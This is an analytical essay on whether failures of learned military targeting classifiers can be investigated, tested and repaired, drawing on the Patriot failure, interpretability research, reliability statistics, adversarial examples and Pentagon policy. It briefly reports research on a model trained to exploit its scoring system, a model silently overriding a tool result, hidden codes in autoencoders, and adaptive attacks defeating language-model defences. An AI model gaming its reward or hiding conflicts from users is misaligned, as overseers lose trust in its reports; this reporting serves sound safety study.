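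Scharre presents repeated errors as a risk of autonomy. He imagines the same targeting software, with the same flaw, in several anti-radar weapons. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, and the crew can stop firing after one bad shot. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles for more than two and a half hours looking for radars by itself, and it may be impossible to recall. A reusable drone that needed no approval to attack could continue until it ran out of missiles. People tend to make different mistakes in war, so a human decision before each attack keeps the same error from recurring. Software without a neural network can also repeat errors in this way.

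Using separate designs, the standard defence against common-mode failure, protects less than one might expect even in hand-written code. In 1986 Leveson and John Knight reported an experiment with 27 programs written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Separately trained networks may have a similar problem. Williams and Yampolskiy cite research suggesting that classifiers rely on features that people cannot see but that hold across different sets of images, so two makers' networks could easily learn the same ones. That would make common-mode failure more likely among learned systems without making it a new kind of failure.

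The argument is weaker when it comes to warning, because Wood and Rebera's point about unknown triggers applies as much to a thousand identical learned weapons as to one.

### When the engineers' theory is wrong

Perrow's accidents require several failures at once, and a bug requires a programmer's mistake. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (later version titled *737-Cabriolet*), proposes a category that requires neither, the epistemic accident. The main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost much of the roof of its forward cabin in flight in 1988, killing a flight attendant. The designers had expected a crack in the aircraft's skin to open a small flap and let the air out safely, but many small cracks joined up instead.

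Downer rejects the assumption that every failure results from an error that somebody could, in principle, have foreseen. In *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a post on the same mailing list, the engineer Squair (2014) says more plainly that engineers' knowledge depends on theories and assumptions as much as on facts, and that the theories may turn out to be "not quite good enough". In *Rational Accidents*, Downer extends the point to reactors and other technologies that must not fail, arguing that because tests and models have limits, undetectable errors can remain after even the most rigorous assessment.

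Flight 243 is an imperfect example, since American investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage. The category can still hold, and it fits the farm lorry better than Perrow's does. A classifier's developers also depend on a theory, though they may never write it down. They assume that the training pictures resemble what the camera will see, and that good results on held-back pictures will continue in the field. If these assumptions fail, the classifier can mislabel a lorry even though everyone followed accepted practice and nothing else went wrong. An aircraft's skin can fail in the same way, so the learned failure would be an old kind of failure.

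The comparison is imperfect, because the 737's designers did not expect their theory to fail, whereas the developers of a classifier expect a certain share of wrong answers but do not know which ones. The bigger difference is in what people can learn from the failure. Engineers learned something from Flight 243 about how ageing aircraft crack, and they could use it to inspect other aircraft. A mislabelled lorry shows developers that their assumption failed for one picture, but to find a better assumption they would have to work out what in the picture the network had responded to.

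## Can investigators find the cause?

The Patriot failure at Dhahran was easier to investigate because GAO's auditors could read the system's code. The Army had already named a cause, and GAO checked it independently from June 1991 to January 1992. The auditors obtained the assembly-language programs (code written almost one machine instruction at a time) for surveillance, tracking and engagement, along with a description of the computer's architecture. They identified the machine instructions that lost precision and repeated the key calculations behind the Army's correction. They also intercepted simulated Scuds at the Patriot test facility in Huntsville to learn how the hardware, software and operators worked together.

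From the explanation, the Army knew which few instructions had caused the failure and the full range of conditions under which it could occur. The range gate's shift depended only on running time and target speed, so anyone could calculate which batteries were in danger before one failed. An engineer could also check the repair by redoing the calculation with the new conversion and seeing whether the error stayed small at 100 hours. That check covered only the known fault, so the Army also ran an endurance test in case long running times caused other problems.

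An investigator of the mislabelled lorry would want the same three things: a cause, a range of conditions and a check on the repair.

### Replaying the failure

The easiest step is to run the same picture through the same model again. A frozen classifier will label it "rocket launcher" every time, so investigators can change the picture slightly, perhaps by painting out the mud or cropping the trees, and see whether the label changes. This can reveal some of the conditions under which the model fails, but only through changes somebody thinks to try. The label may also change only because the edited picture looks unlike anything in the training data.

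Investigators can also replay the picture on a second machine. If the weapon's computer labels it "launcher" and the developers' computer labels it "lorry" with the same weights, the fault is an ordinary bug in the code that runs the model.

Such bugs do occur in AI systems. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models complained that the answers had got worse. The company's engineers found three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third resembles the 24-bit error at Dhahran.

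A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating the probability of every candidate each time. Anthropic's program did this in 16-bit numbers. The chips it ran on work most naturally in 32 bits, so the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two steps in the program could then get different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes the program dropped the most probable token.

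This 16-bit format can store numbers between 8 and 16 only as multiples of one sixteenth. In a simplified example, the best token scores 10.02. One step, working in 32 bits, records that as the top score. The next step keeps only tokens that score at least that much. But it reads the scores in 16 bits, where 10.02 is rounded to 10, so it throws out the best token.

On Skeel's account, the Patriot failed in much the same way, because its program also mixed two precisions, subtracting a crudely converted time from an accurately converted one.

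The two cases also have similar histories. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for dropped tokens, which were caused by a precision mismatch. They removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the mismatch. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of picking the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, and removing it led to new failures. The engineers switched to an exact method and moved more operations to 32-bit precision.

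Engineers did not need to read any model weights to find this, but the diagnosis was much messier than GAO's. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 and undid the change there as a precaution. The company's tests had missed the decline, and in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic adds that its privacy controls kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations they needed. The first bug appeared on 5 August, and Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the root causes, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The bug's behaviour fits Khlaaf's remark, made two years earlier, that software has grown so large and complex that it can seem non-deterministic.

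The case is a reason not to blame the weights too early. It doesn't help investigators when the code runs correctly and the weights still cause the system to identify a lorry as a launcher.

A second round of complaints, in spring 2026, involved both kinds of cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* concerns a programming tool built on the same models. One cause was an ordinary caching bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm it. Another was a line in the standing instructions that told the model to use no more than 25 words between actions. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from that line. Engineers then ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3 percent drop.

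That method found a cause, and anyone can check the repair by rerunning the test without the line. But Anthropic did not explain why shorter messages led to worse code, so nobody could tell from the diagnosis which other instructions would do similar damage.

### Looking for others like it

An investigator who has many failures to study can look for what they have in common. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company did this with a harmless habit, after its models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Staff noticed the habit in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch of a new model.

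Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then looked at the training of that personality, in which an automatic score rewarded some outputs over others. Researchers compared outputs for the same task with and without the creatures, and the score favoured the ones with creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited.

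So a learned quirk had a traceable cause, in something that people had written. Its range was harder to pin down. Anyone who concluded from the 66.7 percent that the problem was confined to the Nerdy personality would have been wrong, because the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in outputs without it. OpenAI's explanation is that some of the model's own outputs went back into its training data and carried the habit with them. A further search of that data found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which nobody had been counting. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

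OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it did not report a training run that differed only in that reward, which would have been the cleanest check. It also had an enormous number of conversations to search, whereas an army investigating a strike might have only one picture.

### Changing the training data

An investigator who has only one picture can turn to the training data. If the investigator suspects that the network learned to associate launchers with muddy fields, the developers could remove the pictures of launchers in mud from the training set, retrain the network and test it on the picture of the lorry.

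The result of this experiment can be due to chance. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If the new model gets the lorry right, the missing pictures may not be the reason. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) remove this randomness by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so any difference between the two models comes from the change in the data. They ask, as an accident investigator would, how this particular model would have behaved if its training data had been different.

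Retraining for every suspicion is expensive, so their method predicts the result. Give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it is not. Let $f(\mathbf{w})$ be the loss of the finished model on the lorry picture. The prediction is

$$\hat f(\mathbf{w})=f(\mathbf{1})+\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i-1)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ means that every example is included. Leaving out example $i$ changes the predicted loss by $-\partial f/\partial w_i$. The hard part is calculating that derivative, because the computer has to work backwards through every update of the training run.

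In a hypothetical case, the network gave "lorry" a probability of 0.2, a loss of about 1.6. Of the 50,000 training pictures, 500 show launchers in mud. Each of these has a derivative of 0.002, meaning that leaving it out should lower the loss by about 0.002. Leaving out all 500 should lower the loss by 1.0, to about 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55. The network would then classify the picture as a lorry.

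Ilyas and Engstrom tested predictions of how a model's losses would change if some of its training data were removed, by removing random 1 percent portions of the data and retraining the model. For a small image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with about two billion weights, trained further on examples of instructions, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

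These impressive numbers depend on the training process being smooth, meaning that a slight change in the weight on an example changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training routines are not smooth, although developers can often build a version that is. Developers would also have to keep the model's starting weights and the order of the data. An investigator cannot put any of this in place after an accident.

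Long training runs also make the cause harder to find. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the calculation overflows over thousands of steps of initial training, and that researchers who stabilise it must still retrain the model to find out whether the scores are right. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that tracing a large language model's bad output back to its source is hard because the effect of one training example is spread thinly over a vast number of weights.

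When this method works, it identifies a cause of sorts, as a list of pictures, and retraining checks the repair. The list does not show the range of conditions in which the failure occurs. Someone still has to look at the 500 pictures, decide that the mud matters rather than the tracks or the low sun, and test that idea on new pictures.

### Tracing what happens inside

Interpretability researchers try to answer that question from inside the network. Each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A common way to trace an answer goes like this:

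1. Record the activations for a great many inputs.
2. Train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a large dictionary. The patterns are called features.
3. Look at the inputs in which a feature is strongest and name it after what they share, such as "wheels" or "mud".
4. For one particular answer, estimate how strongly each feature pushed the network towards it. Researchers draw the result as an attribution graph.
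5. Change the activations, run the network again and see whether the answer changes.

The names in step 3 are the least reliable part of the process. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a name that fits one set of data well may not fit another.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a small puzzle studied at Anthropic with an attribution graph. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph showed that the network had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that the feature for that answer outweighed the one for the tool's result.

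Their paper is mainly about a newer method that replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. One copy of the model learns to turn a list of activations $h$ into a short text, and another learns to turn the text back into activations $\hat h$. The pair is trained to make the average of $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ small. The finished pairs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

The method helped researchers find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The texts had referred to a Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the texts mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned any other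 foreign language. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data and left the answers in the original language, and they later found data that fitted this description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the discovery as corroborating evidence. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a shorter summary for the public, states that the data caused the behaviour. That is likely, but a direct test would be to train a model without those examples.

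The paper reports that the texts often contain false statements about the input, and that more training did not reduce the rate. Broad themes are more reliable than details, so a text might correctly indicate a Korean dynasty but name the wrong king. The researchers also edited texts, converted them back into activations and put the result into the model, for example to make it plan a rhyme on "mouse" instead of "rabbit". This worked about half the time.

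Other researchers doubt that a good reconstruction shows that a text is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitoring model could pick out the true account of an activation. The model chose the true account over accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account with one, two or four falsified claims, it chose correctly only 56 to 64 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Such a text could therefore be about the right event and still mislead an investigator about what happened.

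*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that, in an artificial setting where the truth was known, the paired models consistently developed private codes in which false wording helped the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own system by paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French, and the reconstruction barely suffered. That rules out codes that depend on phrasing, but it is weaker evidence against false content, because a false statement keeps its meaning when translated.

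In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims the method makes, but they also found that long training can make it worse at some auditing tasks. Mossing helped develop the method.

The best available figure for how often such tools find a cause comes from a test in which the cause was already known. Anthropic gave AI agents a model that its researchers had trained, for an earlier study, to exploit flaws in its scoring system, and asked the agents to find out what was wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with the new method identified the underlying cause in only 12 percent of runs without seeing the training data. Agents that could only talk to the model, or that used sparse autoencoders, almost never did.

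For now, feature tracing provides promising ideas about the cause of a failure, but investigators have to confirm them by other means. It seldom shows the full range of conditions under which the failure occurs, and investigators still have to run the repaired model to check the repair. Researchers have also adopted more modest goals. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how neural networks work and now gives more effort to nearer-term uses, including forensic investigation of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", as its members explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

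Nearly all this evidence comes from language models, studied by people who had the weights, the training data and plenty of computing power. An image classifier has activations too, so the same steps could apply to it. But an army that bought its classifier from a contractor may have only the finished model.

### Gaps in the older record

Investigators of older weapons often had less to work with than GAO did. No recorder was running at Alpha Battery, the Defense Science Board's full report on the 2003 shootdowns is classified, and nobody has established why a Patriot missile hit the F/A-18. The cause of the F-22s' trouble over the Pacific is still secret. Secrecy would hamper an inquiry into a learned weapon at least as much, because training data and training records could be kept secret as well as code.

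A missing recording affects the two kinds of inquiry differently. GAO could explain the Dhahran failure without one because the code showed what any battery would do after 100 hours. Investigators of the lorry mistake needed the picture because nobody could work out from the weights what the camera had seen. Once they had it, they could reproduce the mistake exactly, as often as they liked, which nobody investigating the F/A-18 could do.

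### Predicting the next failure

An explanation given after an accident may be merely plausible. The explanation for the Patriot failure could be tested because it predicted further failures. An engineer could have left a battery running for more than 20 hours and checked whether it lost its targets.

Investigators could put a diagnosis of a learned system to the same test. If they think mud made the classifier mislabel the lorry, they should write down, before testing, which new pictures it will get wrong and which similar ones it will get right. Suppose it mislabels 1 percent of farm vehicles overall, and they choose 100 pictures they expect it to mislabel. If it mislabels 60, the diagnosis has some predictive value, because the classifier would get only about one wrong in 100 pictures chosen at random. They should leave out pictures that anybody would expect to cause trouble, such as a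 lorry half buried in snow.

One success would prove little, since companies choose which investigations to publish. Repeated successes by people who had not built the system would remove much of the reason to think that investigators cannot find the causes of learned failures. The case of the Russian answers comes closest so far. The researchers used a trace inside the model to make a correct prediction about its training data, but this showed where the fault had come from, not which prompt would trigger it next.

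## Could testing have found the flaw first?

An explanation that predicts failures is most useful before anyone depends on the system. One long run against a simulated Scud would have exposed the Patriot's clock error before Dhahran. It is harder to say whether any test would have caught the mislabelled lorry. Part of the difficulty is common to all software, because a run of successful tests is only limited evidence that a program is reliable.

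### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers try a system $n$ times and it never fails. If it has a probability $p$ of failing on each trial, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually rule out a value of $p$ only if it would make the record less than 5 percent likely. The highest failure rate they cannot rule out is therefore given by

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

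After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. To show that a Patriot battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile less than once in a million encounters, testers would need three million encounters without a mistake. Patriot batteries had a comparable number of encounters during the whole 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The same rule works for hours of running time:

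| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 12 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34,000 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied similar arithmetic to aircraft. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running 10,000 copies of the system would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, they calculated, though budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

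They also examined the obvious ways around the problem. One is to measure how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs, and then extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 percent of its inputs after the first bug was removed and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

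Another workaround is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and let the versions vote. This helps a great deal if the versions fail independently, but testers cannot confirm that they do. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Testers could run both for a century and would probably never see a joint failure.

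Butler and Finelli allow one partial exception, for systems that make decisions rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a program handles one input a day and testers can try ten a second, checking the aviation requirement takes only 1.3 years. A computer could run an image classifier on stored pictures at that speed, but the test would use about 400 million pictures, and somebody would have to supply the right answers. At five seconds a picture, one person working without a break would need 66 years to label them.

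Other specialists in software reliability agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, but another part recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

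So the complaint that trials cannot prove a learned weapon safe enough also applies to weapons with hand-written software. It is also less serious than it sounds, because few weapons have to be as reliable as an airliner's controls. Testers can check a failure rate of one in 1,000 with a few thousand trials, provided the trials resemble the war.

### Knowing where to look

Butler and Finelli's waiting times apply to testers who feed a program inputs and check the outputs without looking inside. Testers who know how the program works can get by with far less testing. A program that sounds an alarm below 500 feet follows the same instructions at 300 feet as at 400. One test at 400 feet therefore covers most of the range below 500, and the tester can concentrate on values around 500, where a programmer may have written "below" instead of "at or below".

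A single well-chosen test would have been enough to expose each of the older defects. A long run would have exposed the Patriot's, and a simulated flight across the 180th meridian would probably have exposed the F-22's.

No line of the Patriot's code contained the 20-hour limit, so a tester looking for rules like "500 feet" would have missed it. The tester would have had to list the quantities the program worked with, such as running time and target speed, and push each one to an extreme. A person could write that list in an afternoon. Some hand-written code is harder to test, because faults like race conditions depend on timing that no such list includes.

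A classifier that reads images of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 input values. Setting one to its minimum or maximum turns one pixel black or white. None of these values represents snow, mud or a low sun. The classifier's label changes from "lorry" to "launcher" at boundaries that nobody specified and nobody has listed.

Testers also cannot assume that a system that gets one case right will get similar cases right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently language models answer questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, at Google, wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently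 across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8 percent.

Some of that fall is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each 97 percent likely to be right will all be right only 89 percent of the time. The questions are also harder for the models than everyday use would be, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one leading model had got wrong. The result still counts against the tester's shortcut, because the best five models each got at least one right answer in every family, so they could do the tasks, but success on one question did not guarantee success on a near copy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Target recognition is also a visual task, though armies may use quite different models for it.

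If engineers cannot find a model's limits by inspecting it, they can still limit where and when it is used. Khlaaf proposes borrowing from self-driving cars the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. For the lorry classifier, it might specify one type of camera, daylight, no snow, and heights between 500 and 3,000 metres. Testers could then sample those conditions, and commanders would know not to use the classifier in snow. Khlaaf argues that without such a description nobody can evaluate the risks of general-purpose AI models, because they have too many possible uses.

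Testing a classifier against a list of conditions gives testers some of what they have with written code. But ten conditions with five settings each make 9,765,625 combinations, which is too many to photograph vehicles in all of them. The list also contains only the conditions that people think matter, and the classifier may respond to something else.

### When the conditions change

The pictures that developers hold back for testing come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training pictures. A good score therefore shows that the classifier can handle similar pictures, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform after a distribution shift.

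In a US Air Force trial, an experimental program for recognising targets performed well in perfect conditions, when its sensor viewed the ground at a slant and there was only one surface-to-surface missile to find. When the program received data from another sensor and had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the trial in December 2021, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

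Simpson was more worried that the program had reported 90 percent confidence. At that level, about 10 labels in 100 should have been wrong, but about 75 were. An operator who checked only low-confidence labels would have missed most of the mistakes.

Simpson did not say how many pictures were used, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders cannot tell which change caused the failure. The case also supports testing more than the headline suggests, because the Air Force found the weakness in a trial, by changing conditions that anyone could name. An experienced tester would think to try a new viewing angle, just as they would think to try crossing the date line.

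Finding pictures for such trials is harder. Cummings told Defense One that brittleness results from too much data of one type and too little of others. Makers of self-driving cars can film more pedestrians. Armed forces may have a great deal of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and they cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from all sides. The shortage affects the test pictures as much as the training pictures. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial pictures, but if the same generator supplies both sets, both can be missing the same thing.

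Even an unchanged test can miss differences between models. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained several copies of the same model on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost the same on held-back data, but their scores differed much more on distorted pictures or, for a model that looked for eye disease, on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

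If every launcher in the training pictures stands in mud and every lorry stands on tarmac, a network can separate them by the launch tubes or by the mud, and both rules get a perfect score on held-back pictures from the same collection. The random starting weights may decide which rule the network learns. More trials on such pictures lower the $3/n$ bound on the failure rate, but they cannot show which rule the network learned, so the bound does not apply to lorries on a muddy farm.

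Written programs can differ in a similar way, since two teams working from one specification will handle unmentioned cases differently. But a reader can compare the two programs and find the line where they differ, whereas testers comparing two networks have to find a picture on which the networks disagree. Testers can make use of this by training ten copies and having people review the pictures that the copies classify differently. This finds doubtful cases without anyone having to guess them in advance, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all ten copies share.

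### An opponent who chooses the inputs

The difficult pictures discussed so far arose by chance, but in war someone may try to produce them. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a learned system misjudges it. The usual way to make one is to adapt the network's training procedure to change the input so that the network's error increases.

An attacker who has the network leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture $x$ to increase the loss $L$:

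$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Every pixel becomes lighter or darker by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction makes the right answer less likely. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent of the range from black to white, and changing a pixel from black to white would shift the gap between the scores for "launcher" and "lorry" by 0.03 on average. One pixel then moves the gap by only 0.0003, but 10,000 pixels move it by 3. If "lorry" was ahead by 2, "launcher" is now ahead by 1, and a person would hardly see a difference in the image.

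An average test score is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform against an enemy. Testers estimate the failure rate from the pictures they expect, but an enemy can choose which pictures the classifier sees. If one possible picture in a billion fools it, 3,000 trials will almost certainly find none, and an enemy who can find one may use it every time.

An enemy in the field usually cannot edit the image inside the weapon's computer. They have to paint the vehicle or park it differently, and the change must still work from other angles and in other light. They may also lack a copy of the network, though images made to fool one network often fool another. Camouflage and decoys also fooled older sensors and people.

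Hand-written code is also vulnerable to inputs chosen by an attacker. For example, a program might read a message's length from the message itself and copy that many characters without checking. The program could pass millions of tests on ordinary messages, where the length is correct, and still let an attacker take control of the computer by sending a false length. Security engineers therefore don't rely on average failure rates either. They use tools that generate millions of malformed inputs.

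The difference is in how common the weak points are. A program may contain many exploitable flaws, but most inputs are nowhere near one. With an ordinary, unhardened image classifier, researchers can find a small damaging change to nearly every picture they try. Finding a message length that breaks a program therefore reveals a new flaw, while finding one more picture that fools the classifier only confirms a known weakness.

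Defences have improved since 2019, when Horowitz and colleagues knew of no solution. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. Their best classifier labelled about 94 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, and about 74 percent after an attack that could change each pixel by up to 3 percent of its range. Around 2018, the comparable figure for attacked pictures was under half. Williams and Yampolskiy note that such gains come with some loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, because the networks ignore the subtle patterns that attackers exploit.

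Published defences also tend to look better than they are. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They designed attacks for each defence and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The inventors of most of the defences had reported that attacks almost never worked, but they had tested against attackers who did not adapt. The new attacks consisted of text, so the 90 percent figure doesn't carry over to vehicle classifiers, but testing a classifier's defences only against attackers who don't adapt would be the same mistake.

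Testers can use the attackers' methods too. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues deliberately searched for conditions that would make a trained agent fail, and found failures that random trials would have been extremely unlikely to reach. Such a search is the best answer to the $3/n$ limit for learned systems because it can find very rare failures quickly, but if it finds none, it doesn't give testers a figure for the failure rate.

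### Proof instead of trials

Engineers can sometimes prove that a neural network never gives a certain wrong answer without testing every input, just as mathematicians can prove something about all numbers without trying each one. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its rules fill a table of about two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 units and five inputs, including the distance between the two aircraft and the speed of each.

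In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method for proving properties of such networks. One property was that, within stated ranges of distance and speed, a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. A verifier can follow a range of inputs through this step. If $a$ lies between 1 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 3, then $2a-b$ lies between $-1$ and 4, and the unit's output lies between 0 and 4. Such ranges quickly become too wide to prove anything, so the verifier handles negative and positive totals as separate cases. With 300 units there could be $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, about $2\times10^{90}$. The method works because it can rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

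Katz and colleagues proved most of the properties they tried. For others they found an input that broke the property, which is the kind of result testing looks for. A proof covers every input in its range, so the $3/n$ bound does not apply to it.

An engineer can know more about one of ACAS Xu's 45 networks than about many hand-written programs, which is strong evidence against the view that learned systems are untestable by nature. But ACAS Xu is a favourable case, because its five inputs have physical meanings and the original table provides right answers. Nobody can write down which sets of 10,000 pixels show a lorry, so a verifier cannot be used to prove that an image classifier recognises one.

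For image classifiers, engineers prove something narrower, for example that changing each pixel by up to 1 percent will not alter the label of one particular picture. By the mid-2020s, tools in an annual competition for neural network verifiers could handle some classifiers with millions of weights, but mostly for small changes like these. Such a proof does not show that the label is correct, and it does not apply to other pictures. It also does not cover snow, which changes many pixels by far more than 1 percent.

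Rounding errors, like those in the Patriot's software, can also undermine proofs of a network's robustness. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this rounding to construct images that fooled networks whose robustness a verifier had supposedly proved.

### American rules and the people to apply them

The main US policy on testing such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Its stated purpose includes minimising the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, but sets no maximum failure rate. Testing against adaptive opponents is the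 right standard, given what attackers can do to a fixed defence.

The first version of the directive listed software coding errors as a cause of failure, along with human error, malfunctions, enemy cyber attacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The last of these would include snow, if a classifier had not been trained on it. The directive thus put bugs and distribution shift under one heading, years before armed forces used many learned systems.

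All American weapons have to go through testing and reviews. According to a Pentagon announcement, the 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons also requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before anyone develops or fields it, unless the weapon is exempt. Whether a weapon needs this extra review therefore depends partly on whether it counts as autonomous, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement about which weapons do.

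The directive might not cover the lorry case. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets to people. It would cover a classifier inside a munition that attacks by itself, but not the same classifier, with the same errors, if it only recommended the lorry as a target and an officer ordered the strike.

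CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the update to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, and says that evaluation should show how such systems behave and where they fail. Yearly reviews suit a technology that changes this fast, but policy is generally moving towards speed. The January 2026 strategy memo of the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new secondary name, is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance".

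Rules on testing need people to apply them. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the armed services' realistic trials of major weapons and reports on them to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The services do run most of the trials themselves, but they also want the weapons, which is why Congress created an independent office. Meanwhile, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys autonomous systems, began late in 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and CSIS reports that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it for the 2027 fiscal year.

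## Can the flaw be repaired?

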